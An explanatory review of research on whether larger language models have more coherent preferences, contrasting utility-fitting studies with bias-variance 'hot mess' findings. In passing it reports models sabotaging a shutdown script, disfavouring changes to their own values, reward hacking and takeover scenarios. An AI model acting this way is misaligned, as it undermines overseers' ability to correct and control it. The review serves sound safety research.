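# Rising preference coherence and rising behavioural incoherence in larger AI models

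## The two findings and the terms they share

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on large amounts of text. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them for longer. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems might cause harm, want to know whether models become more consistent as they become more capable, and so behave more like systems with settled aims. Two lines of research seem to give opposite answers.

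The first finding came in February 2025 from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed language models pairs of possible outcomes and made them choose which they preferred. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted a single ranking of all the outcomes. They concluded that language models already have value systems in a meaningful sense. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presented this as a challenge to the common view of language models as capable but passive tools.

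The second answer came out of the Fellows Program of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in early 2026. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated the mistakes that recur on every attempt from random ones that vary between attempts. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its error. As models got bigger, the random share shrank on easy tasks but stayed the same or grew on hard ones.

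The two kinds of failure call for different safeguards. If a system that runs part of a power station has learned a slightly wrong goal and pursues it reliably, a second run will repeat the mistake, so its makers have to find and correct the goal before they hand over control. If the system errs at random, repeated runs will often disagree, and comparing them will catch many of the mistakes, at least where somebody can still undo an action. Hägele and colleagues picture an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They conclude that safety researchers should worry relatively more about flaws in what developers train models to do, such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on the training measure without doing the job. Mazeika and colleagues conclude instead that developers should inspect the values that models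 have acquired and rewrite them directly.

### The conjecture of 2023

The second view began as a blog post. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was responding to a familiar AI risk scenario in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world in single-minded pursuit of a slightly wrong goal. The scenario requires the machine to be extremely coherent as well as extremely intelligent, and he observed that people are intelligent but incoherent. He also thought failures caused by incoherence were less likely to come as a surprise, because incoherence is visible at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with a wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with human interests.

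Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying fourteen researchers he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed sixty entities in all, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. One group then sorted all sixty by intelligence. A separate group sorted them by coherence, which he explained as how well one fixed set of goals accounts for what the entity does. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models, the entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

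Sohl-Dickstein fairly called this survey a pilot. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed wildly about coherence, so they may not have been answering the same question. He also suggested that the trend could come from human misjudgment. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, liked the survey but found the arguments too weak to support the conclusions in any significant way. That seems right, since the survey measures researchers' opinions about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked for objective measures to replace those opinions, and *The Hot Mess of AI*, which he co-wrote, tries to supply one.

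### Why the same question gets different answers

Both lines of work depend on the fact that a language model may give different answers to the same question. A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If a model gives "A" a probability of 70% and "B" a probability of 30%, asking ten times will produce about seven As and three Bs. A long answer involves thousands of these draws, and an early one can change everything after it.

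A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At 1.0, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used 1.0 and asked the model each question ten times to measure how often it chose an outcome.

Answers vary much more in some models than in others. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 twenty times to say who it was, and it took the same position every time. When they asked the same question twenty times of a version with extra training on insecure code, its replies fell into five incompatible identities.

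Graham and colleagues, though, name two reasons a model's answers may vary even if it isn't confused. The first is ambiguity, since a question with two reasonable readings can get two reasonable answers. They cite an experiment in which models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that obeying the shutdown took priority over finishing the work. The second reason is indifference. When a model must choose between two options and prefers neither, some trivial association may decide its answer.

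### Preferences, rankings and utility

These researchers use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything. They measured preferences in two ways. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would choose when the answer has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the task they had picked. This measures enacted preferences, which show in what the model does and which economists and many AI papers call "revealed preferences". Wang and colleagues found that, with this method too, more capable models chose more consistently.

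A model's individual preferences form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity can be illustrated with three of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, which were receiving a horse, receiving a kayak and receiving $10. If a model prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the $10, transitivity requires it to prefer the horse to the $10. If it prefers the $10 instead, its preferences are circular, and a trader could exploit it by charging a little for each swap it wants. After three swaps, it would hold what it started with and have less money. Wang and colleagues mention this risk, which philosophers call a Dutch book, as one reason to care whether AI systems have stable preferences.

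Circular preferences can also occur by chance. Three options make three pairs, and if a coin flip decides each pair, there are eight equally likely patterns of choice, two of which are circular. A model that answered at random would therefore have a cycle probability of 25%, which is the baseline for interpreting lower values.

Where both conditions hold, a utility function can represent the whole ranking. It gives each outcome *x* a number *U*(*x*), such that *U*(*x*) is greater than *U*(*y*) exactly when the model prefers *x* to *y*. The horse might get 3, the kayak 2 and the $10 1. Scores of 900, 2 and 1 would work equally well, since only the order counts so far. If the preferences form a circle, no numbers will work, because *U*(horse) would have to be greater than itself.

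No real model is perfectly consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues find the set of scores that best predicts a model's choices and then measure how accurate the predictions are. They call this accuracy the utility fit. In practice, preference coherence means a good utility fit and few circular preferences. It doesn't measure whether the preferences are good, so a model that consistently ranked human extinction above every other outcome could pass all these tests.

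### Bias and variance

The second line of work divides error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose two people shoot at a target. One puts all her shots in a tight group to the left of the centre, which is mostly bias, and adjusting her sights could correct it. That wouldn't help the other shooter, whose error is mostly variance because his shots scatter all round the centre. For a language model, the centre of the target is the correct answer and the shots are repeated attempts at the same task. Sohl-Dickstein had already used these terms in a footnote to the 2023 post, where he conjectured that variance would dominate when a superintelligent AI fails to do what people want.

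Hägele and colleagues use the standard formula, in which total error is the average squared distance from the target:

Error = Bias² + Variance

They then define error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A value of 0 means that every failure is the same, and a value of 1 means that none of the error is systematic. Suppose the first shooter's group is centred 3 centimetres from the middle of the target, measured horizontally, with a variance of 1. Her error is 3² + 1 = 10, and her error-incoherence is 0.1. After practice, the group is centred 1 centimetre from the middle and the variance is 0.5. Her error falls to 1.5, but her error-incoherence rises to about 0.33. Both her bias and her scatter have shrunk, but a larger share of the remaining error is random because the bias shrank faster.

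So a rising share does not mean that a model has become more erratic in absolute terms. Hägele and colleagues report that bias and variance both generally fall as models grow, and say they chose the ratio to learn what kind of errors remain, however many there are. Critics think the ratio hides too much. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as hugely incoherent, and the post asks why that should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue goals against human interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent. Both examples are fair, but they concern what one may infer from the ratio and do not cast doubt on the measurements.

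The method also needs a known right answer, such as an exam key or a set of software tests, whereas preference coherence can be measured without one because preferences aren't graded as right or wrong. A model can therefore rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still get a long calculation wrong in a different way each time. Graham and colleagues use "incoherent" in a third sense, for a model whose repeated answers no single agent could sincerely endorse, and other researchers call a reply coherent if it is merely intelligible.

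### Size, capability and the size of the dispute

Writers on both sides do not always mean the same thing by "scale". Strictly, it means a model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted in training. Capability is how well a model scores on general tests. In the abstract of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues write that preference coherence emerges "with scale", but they plot it against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so researchers who want to include them have little choice but to use capability instead. By 2026 many models scored so close to the top of MMLU that it was no longer useful for comparing them. Wang and colleagues switched to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general capability score, on which their twenty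 models ranged from 12 to 57.

Hägele and colleagues varied size directly, by comparing small and large versions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and by training small models of their own. MMLU scores don't isolate size, because a higher-scoring model is often both bigger and newer, with better data and more training in following instructions. A correlation with MMLU therefore can't show which of these differences made the model's choices more consistent. Comparing sizes within one family avoids much of this problem, though it doesn't show much about how the newest models differ from older ones.

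Researchers disagree about how sharply the two findings conflict. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", and in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* they describe it as "task and experiment dependent". They consider their most robust result to be that when models fail at problems that need extended reasoning or action, the failures tend to be mostly random. On that reading, the findings conflict only for larger models on hard tasks. Graham and colleagues take *The Hot Mess of AI* to make the stronger claim that coherence degrades with model size, and they reject it. When they applied more conventional measures of consistency to the same raw data, most showed the opposite trend.

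## Forced-choice experiments on stated preferences

The main evidence for rising preference coherence is an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 23 chat models, most of them from 2024, on 500 outcomes described in text. Eighteen were open models, which anyone can download, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion. The other five were proprietary, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

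### From questions to choice probabilities

The 500 outcomes are short sentences about something that might happen to the model or to the world. In one, the model becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. Others describe a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact, and Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The researchers showed the model two outcomes as option A and option B, described both as "observations about the state of the world", and asked which implied state it would prefer. They told it to respond with only "A" or "B", so it could not reason in writing before choosing.

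Each option is a piece of news, so its value depends on what the model already believes. A model that believes cancer has been cured may give little value to news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation in the revised version of their paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and conclude that different models' scores are not perfectly comparable. The problem is smaller for coherence, which is measured within a single model.

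The researchers put each selected pair of outcomes to the model twenty times, ten with one outcome as option A and ten with the order reversed, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak nine times out of ten when the horse comes first, and six times out of ten when the horse comes second. The pooled result is 15 out of 20, or 75%, which doesn't show the effect of the order or how much the model's answers varied from run to run.

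Position bias makes the swap necessary. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. They infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B" in the same way. Pooling the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and across many models the fitted scores predicted choices much better after pooling than before. This improvement doesn't prove that the model is indifferent, since a model that had misread the question might also fall back on one letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks for position bias more directly by putting the same alternative behind both labels, where a model without the bias should give each label half the probability.

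With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers used 8,965 of them, about 7%, and collected roughly 179,000 answers from each model. They began by pairing each outcome with two others at random and fitting provisional scores. Then, in batches of 500, they added pairs whose scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative, much as a chess game between evenly matched players reveals more about their skill than one between a champion and a beginner. For the final evaluation they used randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fitting.

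### The Thurstonian model

To turn these percentages into a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s to analyse human judgments. It treats the value of an outcome as something that wobbles. Each time the question comes up, the value of outcome *x* is a random draw from a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. If the draws for *x* and *y* are independent, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

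P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy are the centres of the two bell curves and the outcomes' average utilities. σx and σy are the curves' widths, so a large σ means that outcome's value varies a lot from one draw to the next. The denominator is the width of the bell curve for the difference between the two values. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half.

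Suppose the horse has an average utility of 1.0 and a width of 0.6, and the kayak has an average of 0.4 and a width of 0.8. The difference between the averages is 0.6, and the bottom of the fraction is √(0.36 + 0.64), which is 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the horse 73% of the time, close to the 75% in the example above. If both widths were twice as large, the fraction would fall to 0.3 and the prediction to 62%, because the wobble would more often reverse the order.

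Fitting the model means adjusting each outcome's average and width, 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes, until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded percentages. The formula predicts that *x* will be chosen over *y* more than half the time exactly when μx is larger than μy, so it can't reproduce circular preferences. A good fit is therefore evidence of a consistent ranking.

The NeurIPS version includes a baseline in which the researchers fitted the same model to the answers of an imaginary chooser that tossed a coin every time. The resulting scores predicted 50.3% of the held-out choices, no better than guessing, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o's scores.

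### How coherence rises with MMLU

Mazeika and colleagues compared each measure with the models' accuracy on MMLU. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the models fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The paper gives correlations as percentages, so its −76.7% appears as −0.767 in the table. The figures changed somewhat between the first version and the NeurIPS version.

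| Measure | Correlation with MMLU, February 2025 | Correlation with MMLU, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-model loss (prediction error) | −0.767 | replaced by accuracy on held-out pairs, 0.756 |
| Decisiveness | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −0.787 | −0.787 |
| Expected-utility error, odds stated | −0.909 | −0.874 |
| Expected-utility error, odds implied | −0.768 | −0.676 |
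| Instrumentality loss | −0.660 | −0.556 |

The loss, which measures how far the fitted scores are from the recorded choices, fell as MMLU accuracy rose. The correlation was −0.767, so a linear fit on MMLU accuracy accounts for about 59% of the variance in loss between models.

Decisiveness is the average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome of a pair, so a 90–10 split counts as 90%. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. The coin-tosser averaged 58.7% rather than 50%, because twenty tosses seldom split ten and ten. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, which is questionable because completeness allows indifference. A model that is indifferent between a mug and a pen has complete preferences about them. The researchers also acknowledge that a decisive model's preferences might have been set at random for each pair.

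Cycle probability addresses that worry. The researchers measured how often preferences among sets of three outcomes ran in a circle. They took the logarithm, so that a fall from 20% to 10% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%. In both versions they write that cycles drop below 1% in the largest models. However, the NeurIPS version gives GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the set, a logarithm of −1.61, or about 2.5%. That is still about a tenth of the 25% expected by chance. The coin-tosser scored −0.484, or about 33%, which is higher than expected by chance. Perhaps the calculation handles ties in an unusual way, since about 18% of the coin-tosser's pairs would have ended ten to ten.

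### Gambles, means and ends

The strongest correlation concerns gambles. A ranking needs only an order, but an agent that chooses among gambles also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. An agent has the expected-utility property if it values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.5 for a model and $0 has a utility of −0.7, a gamble with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.1. The researchers included such gambles among the options, estimated their utilities from the model's choices, and measured the average gap between these estimates and the weighted averages. If the model's choices gave this gamble a utility of 0.2, the error would be 0.3.

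The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.909. Part of this may be because stronger models are better at arithmetic with stated probabilities, so the researchers also used gambles whose odds the model had to work out for itself. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should match the average score of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap shrank here too, but the correlation was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models build the underlying events into their values. Noise could also account for some of both trends. If a small model answers erratically, all of its scores are noisy, so its score for a gamble will seldom match the weighted average of the outcomes.

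They also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote twenty scenarios, such as one in which Bob either works hard or does not, and each choice has set odds of leading to a promotion or to burning out and leaving the company. If a model values hard work for what it leads to, its utilities for the starting states should follow from its utilities for the outcomes and the odds of reaching them. The instrumentality loss measures how far the utilities depart from this pattern. It fell with capability, though this relationship is the weakest in the table. When the researchers used implausible odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the loss was much higher and no longer fell with capability.

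In a further experiment, the researchers added outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things had reversed. More capable models disfavoured reversals of their strongest preferences more, and the correlation between MMLU and the researchers' score for accepting such changes was −0.64. They caution that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. Like the rest of the ranking, the result comes from answers to hypothetical questions. In free-form answers, more capable models also picked their highest-scoring outcome more often.

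### Reading utilities from inside the model

To check whether the ranking appears only when the model is forced to choose a letter, Mazeika and colleagues looked at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They gave the model outcomes to read one at a time and trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the average and width of each outcome's bell curve. They then tested how well those predictions accounted for the model's choices.

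For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the probe did hardly better than chance, but for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, it came close to the accuracy of the scores fitted directly to the choices. Probes were also more accurate on later layers of a network, which held more usable information about utility than early ones.

The probe results are good evidence that larger models encode something like an outcome's rank as they read it, but it's unclear what exactly they encode. If a model encoded only how pleasant an event sounds to people, a probe could largely rely on that to put an asteroid impact at the bottom. A probe also can't establish that the model uses the information when it chooses. Researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the choices changed too. Larger models also have more activations per layer, which gives the probe more inputs. The published probe results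 cover only five models, three Llama and two Qwen.

### What the measures mix together

Pooling answers removes much of the variation between runs before anyone measures coherence. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *x* over *z* in 70% of runs each. If one asks each question once, the three answers will form a cycle 21% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random answers. If one asks each question twenty times and takes the majority, a cycle will appear only about 3% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the calculation of cycle probability, but that appendix contains robustness checks in the first version and a list of limitations in the second, so it isn't clear which method they used.

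The decisiveness figures partly reflect run-to-run variation, since a model that gives the same answer in all twenty runs has none. The rise in decisiveness therefore suggests that larger models answer these one-letter questions less randomly. But a 50–50 split can come either from a model that varies its answers or from one that always answers "A", whichever option that letter stands for.

The loss has a related problem. It is a cross-entropy, which for a pair with a recorded share *p* and a predicted share *q* is

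Loss = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

For the horse and the kayak, where the record is 75% and the prediction 73%, the loss is 0.564, and even a perfect prediction would have left 0.562. If the model had chosen one outcome 19 times out of 20 and the formula had predicted only 80%, the prediction would be much worse, but the loss would be about 0.29. This is because the lowest possible cross-entropy loss depends on how evenly the model splits its answers, ranging from zero for a unanimous split to 0.693 for a 50–50 one. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have perfectly consistent preferences, and equal scores would describe them exactly, but its loss would be 0.693 on every pair.

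The loss therefore falls both when a model becomes more decisive and when its choices become better ordered. Decisiveness rises with MMLU, so it must account for some of the −0.767 correlation. One could separate the two effects by subtracting each pair's floor from the loss and correlating the remainder with MMLU.

The NeurIPS version uses a better measure, accuracy on held-out pairs, which counts only whether the scores pick the right winner, not how strong the preference is. Preference strength can still affect it somewhat, though. If a model truly favours an outcome 55% of the time, twenty answers will produce a majority for the other outcome about a quarter of the time and a tie about a sixth of the time. Even flawless scores would then seem to get many such pairs wrong, and models with fewer near-even preferences would have higher accuracy.

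Decisiveness alone does not explain GPT-4o's 92.0%. A model that chose at random for each pair and then stuck to its answers would be completely decisive, but a quarter of its triples would be circular and its scores would predict held-out choices little better than chance. The large models in this experiment have a fairly consistent order among the 500 outcomes. The published figures do not show how much of the improvement from small models to large ones comes from better ordering and how much from less hesitation.

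Using MMLU scores as a proxy for scale can confound the result, because models usually answer both MMLU and the preference questions with a letter. A tiny model that struggles to match letters to options will do badly on MMLU and also give inconsistent preferences, whatever it "values". The data points are also not independent, because many of the models are related. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is an updated version of Llama 3.1 70B. With 23 models, a few families have a large influence on the slope.

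The researchers tested whether the scores survive superficial changes by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rewording the question, relabelling the options, and placing the question inside long software logs. The scores barely changed. However, the researchers report these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and results from two fairly capable models provide little evidence about a trend that starts with much weaker ones. Other researchers have since varied the outcomes themselves. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, found much less order among graded versions of the same outcome.

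### Later uses of the method

The original set of models contains nothing from 2025 or later and no reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. The closest thing to a larger rerun is *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), which fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices of 56 models. It is not an independent replication, because it came from the same organisation and Mazeika is one of its co-authors.

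Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that earlier work had asked about hypothetical states of the world, whereas Ren and colleagues placed pairs of conversations in a model's context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Larger and more capable models again gave more coherent answers. Linear probes on twelve open models predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, against 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices. The researchers also asked models to rate single conversations for happiness from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the correlation between these ratings and the scores from paired choices averaged 0.47. The correlation grew with scale, but this average is only moderate for two measures of what should be the same thing.

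Other research groups have also adopted the method, mostly for different purposes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian scores to sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, then checked them against an obvious order, in which saving more members of the same religion, animal species or country scores higher than saving fewer. The scores almost always followed this order, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. The paper also counted each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option, which makes a confused answer look the same as an indifferent one.

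*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by reading the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model. It gives all 500 items the same width, so the formula becomes Φ((μx − μy) / √2), and reports decisiveness and circular preferences as separate statistics, whereas the loss in the original experiment does not separate them. However, it compares versions of a model after training interventions, so its results don't show how either statistic changes with model size. The main evidence from outside the Center for AI Safety for a trend across newer models is the study of enacted preferences by Wang and colleagues, who also found fewer circular preferences among the more capable models.

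## Stress tests of stated preferences

A consistent ranking of a fixed list of outcomes is weaker evidence of settled values than it may seem. If a model's choices never go in a circle, some set of scores will reproduce them, whatever the reason for the choices. A model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would fit a utility function perfectly. Even circular choices fit one if the options are described in enough detail, so that "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" and "a kayak when the alternative is $10" count as different outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that a utility function can always be fitted to a set of pairwise choices. They think the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

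The earlier results are still informative. Mazeika and colleagues fitted scores to some pairs of options and used them to predict choices between others, without changing how the options were described. The method can fail, as it does for their example of a chooser who tosses a coin. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated this test on seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

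Gambles are a harder test because an expected-utility function exists only if preferences satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out all four conditions. Continuity means that if a model prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the $10, some lottery between the horse and the $10 is exactly as good to it as the kayak. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. A model could pass all these tests on one list of outcomes and still choose erratically after someone changed an outcome on the list.

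### Seven versions of each outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar systematically altered the outcomes. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should also prefer the improved version to B, since otherwise its preferences are circular.

The researchers started from the outcomes in the original experiment and dropped categories such as books and careers, where more of something isn't clearly better. For each remaining outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the property that makes it desirable or undesirable and wrote three worse versions and three better ones, with the original in the middle. In a set about a recession, version 1 would be the deepest recession and version 7 the mildest. They call each set of seven a ladder.

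The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to audit 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed three checks. GPT-5.5 had to pick the better version in at least 95% of paired comparisons and put all seven versions in the right order from a shuffled list. The third check, whether each step changed only the intended property, was lenient. Only 9 ladders passed it cleanly, but the researchers also kept the 115 with inconclusive results if they passed the other two checks.

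The main experiment compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. This required about 420,000 questions for each of 16 model configurations, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per version, so each configuration produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the versions improve, which the researchers call strict monotonicity.

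Suppose the seven versions win 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of their 20 trials against some statement. The win rate rises with each version, from 0.10 to 0.90, so the curve passes. If version 6 wins only 12 trials, its win rate is 0.60, below version 5's 0.65. The curve then fails, because the model chose version 6 less often than version 5 even though version 6 is better.

Models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time on average when asked to compare them directly, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. That second figure includes a base model, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, which scored 10.1%. Without it, the figure is about 63%. Ladders with an unclear order are unlikely to explain the failures, since the same models could say which version was better.

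### Small dips and flat lines

The test is strict. In the failing curve above, the model still chose both version 5 and version 6 over the statement more than half the time, so its majority choices are not circular. Even a model whose true probabilities matched the passing curve exactly, and which answered each trial independently, would fail more than half the time because of chance dips in samples of 20.

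Ajayi and colleagues reduced that kind of luck by setting the temperature to zero. But at zero, a model that leans 52% towards an option picks it every time, so a shift to 49% between neighbouring versions can turn a win rate of 1 into 0. They report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1 and treat this as decisive commitment, but at this temperature such win rates are weak evidence of how strong the preference was.

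They anticipated the complaint about small dips and used more lenient measures. Isotonic regression finds the never-falling curve closest to the observed one, and the score is the share of the variation that this curve explains. For the failing curve above, the best fit replaces 0.65 and 0.60 with 0.625 each and explains 99.7% of the variation. The average across all models was 93.2%. However, the published measure takes the better of a rising and a falling fit, so a curve that fell steadily would also score 100%.

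The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether better versions win reliably more often overall, and it found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of curves. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80% of the version–statement pairs and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a trial in which the model picked the ladder's version than to one in which it did not. The score averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the version numbers.

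Improving an outcome therefore usually makes models choose it more often, but the order from one step to the next is unreliable. The 59.5% figure does not mean that two-fifths of a model's preferences are incoherent. *Incoherent Values?* defines a count of reversals too large to attribute to chance, which would show how many failures are slight, but reports no results for it.

The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects all seven versions every time has a win rate of 0 throughout. That may be sensible, since no version of a recession should be preferred to a cure for cancer, but a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass too. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%, and its average curves were notably flat.

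The researchers also found that pass rates varied by subject, from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species among models without reasoning. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would make religion and personal freedom harder to order. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only three of the 100 ladders cover personal freedom, four cover life and species, and one covers religion.

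### Model size and reasoning

The clearest evidence on size comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested in Nano, Mini and standard sizes. In the table, "flawless ladders" are those on which the model got every direct comparison right.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct comparisons correct | Flawless ladders (of 100) | Curves that never fall | Variation explained by isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
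| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 24 | 25.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 56 | 54.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 70 | 41.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 64 | 58.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 79 | 74.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 85 | 58.6% | 91.4% |

Mini does best on the curves, with or without reasoning, and also ranks first in both cases on the softer isotonic measure. So the strictness of the test can't fully explain why the largest model falls behind. Outside this family, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed on 60.0% of curves and Ministral with 3 billion on 58.2%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

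Developers often distil small models from larger ones, training them to imitate the larger models' outputs. Ajayi and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell which differences between the three sizes come from size itself. They conjecture that distillation may make the smaller model more coherent, but their data can't test this.

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 33 points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the standard model. Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it, which is why the researchers think reasoning matters more than scale. Some of the gain may come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with a significant upward trend fell at every size when reasoning was on. But the isotonic fit and the held-out predictions also improved, so flatter curves can't account for all of the gain. Reasoning added only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron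 3 Super, and it lowered the pass rate by 9 points for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The evidence that reasoning produces coherence therefore comes mostly from one family.

### Indifference and missing preferences

Some reversals could also be explained by indifference, which Graham and colleagues name as one reason that answers vary. When a model is indifferent but has to choose, whatever breaks the tie will look like a preference.

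In the original experiment, GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently by nationality, ranking lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the same eleven countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others.

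The result is a good reason to distrust the country ranking as a measure of GPT-4o's values. The model's preferences could still be orderly, since indifference can be consistent too. It could also have a slight bias that "No preference" hides, since developers train chatbots to avoid offensive answers and that training may favour this reply. The experiment covered one model and one kind of question, and it averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves.

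Khan and colleagues also tried more trivial changes on five large models. They reversed the order of the survey answers, or asked for the answer's text instead of its number, and the resulting shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In the original study, by contrast, rewording and relabelling barely changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The experiments differ in format, and a survey with graded answers gives a model more ways to shift than a choice between two outcomes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines a similar weakness by checking whether one utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce answers to several types of question about flights, hotels and apartments. However, it tests a model's judgment of what a described person wants, not the model's own preferences.

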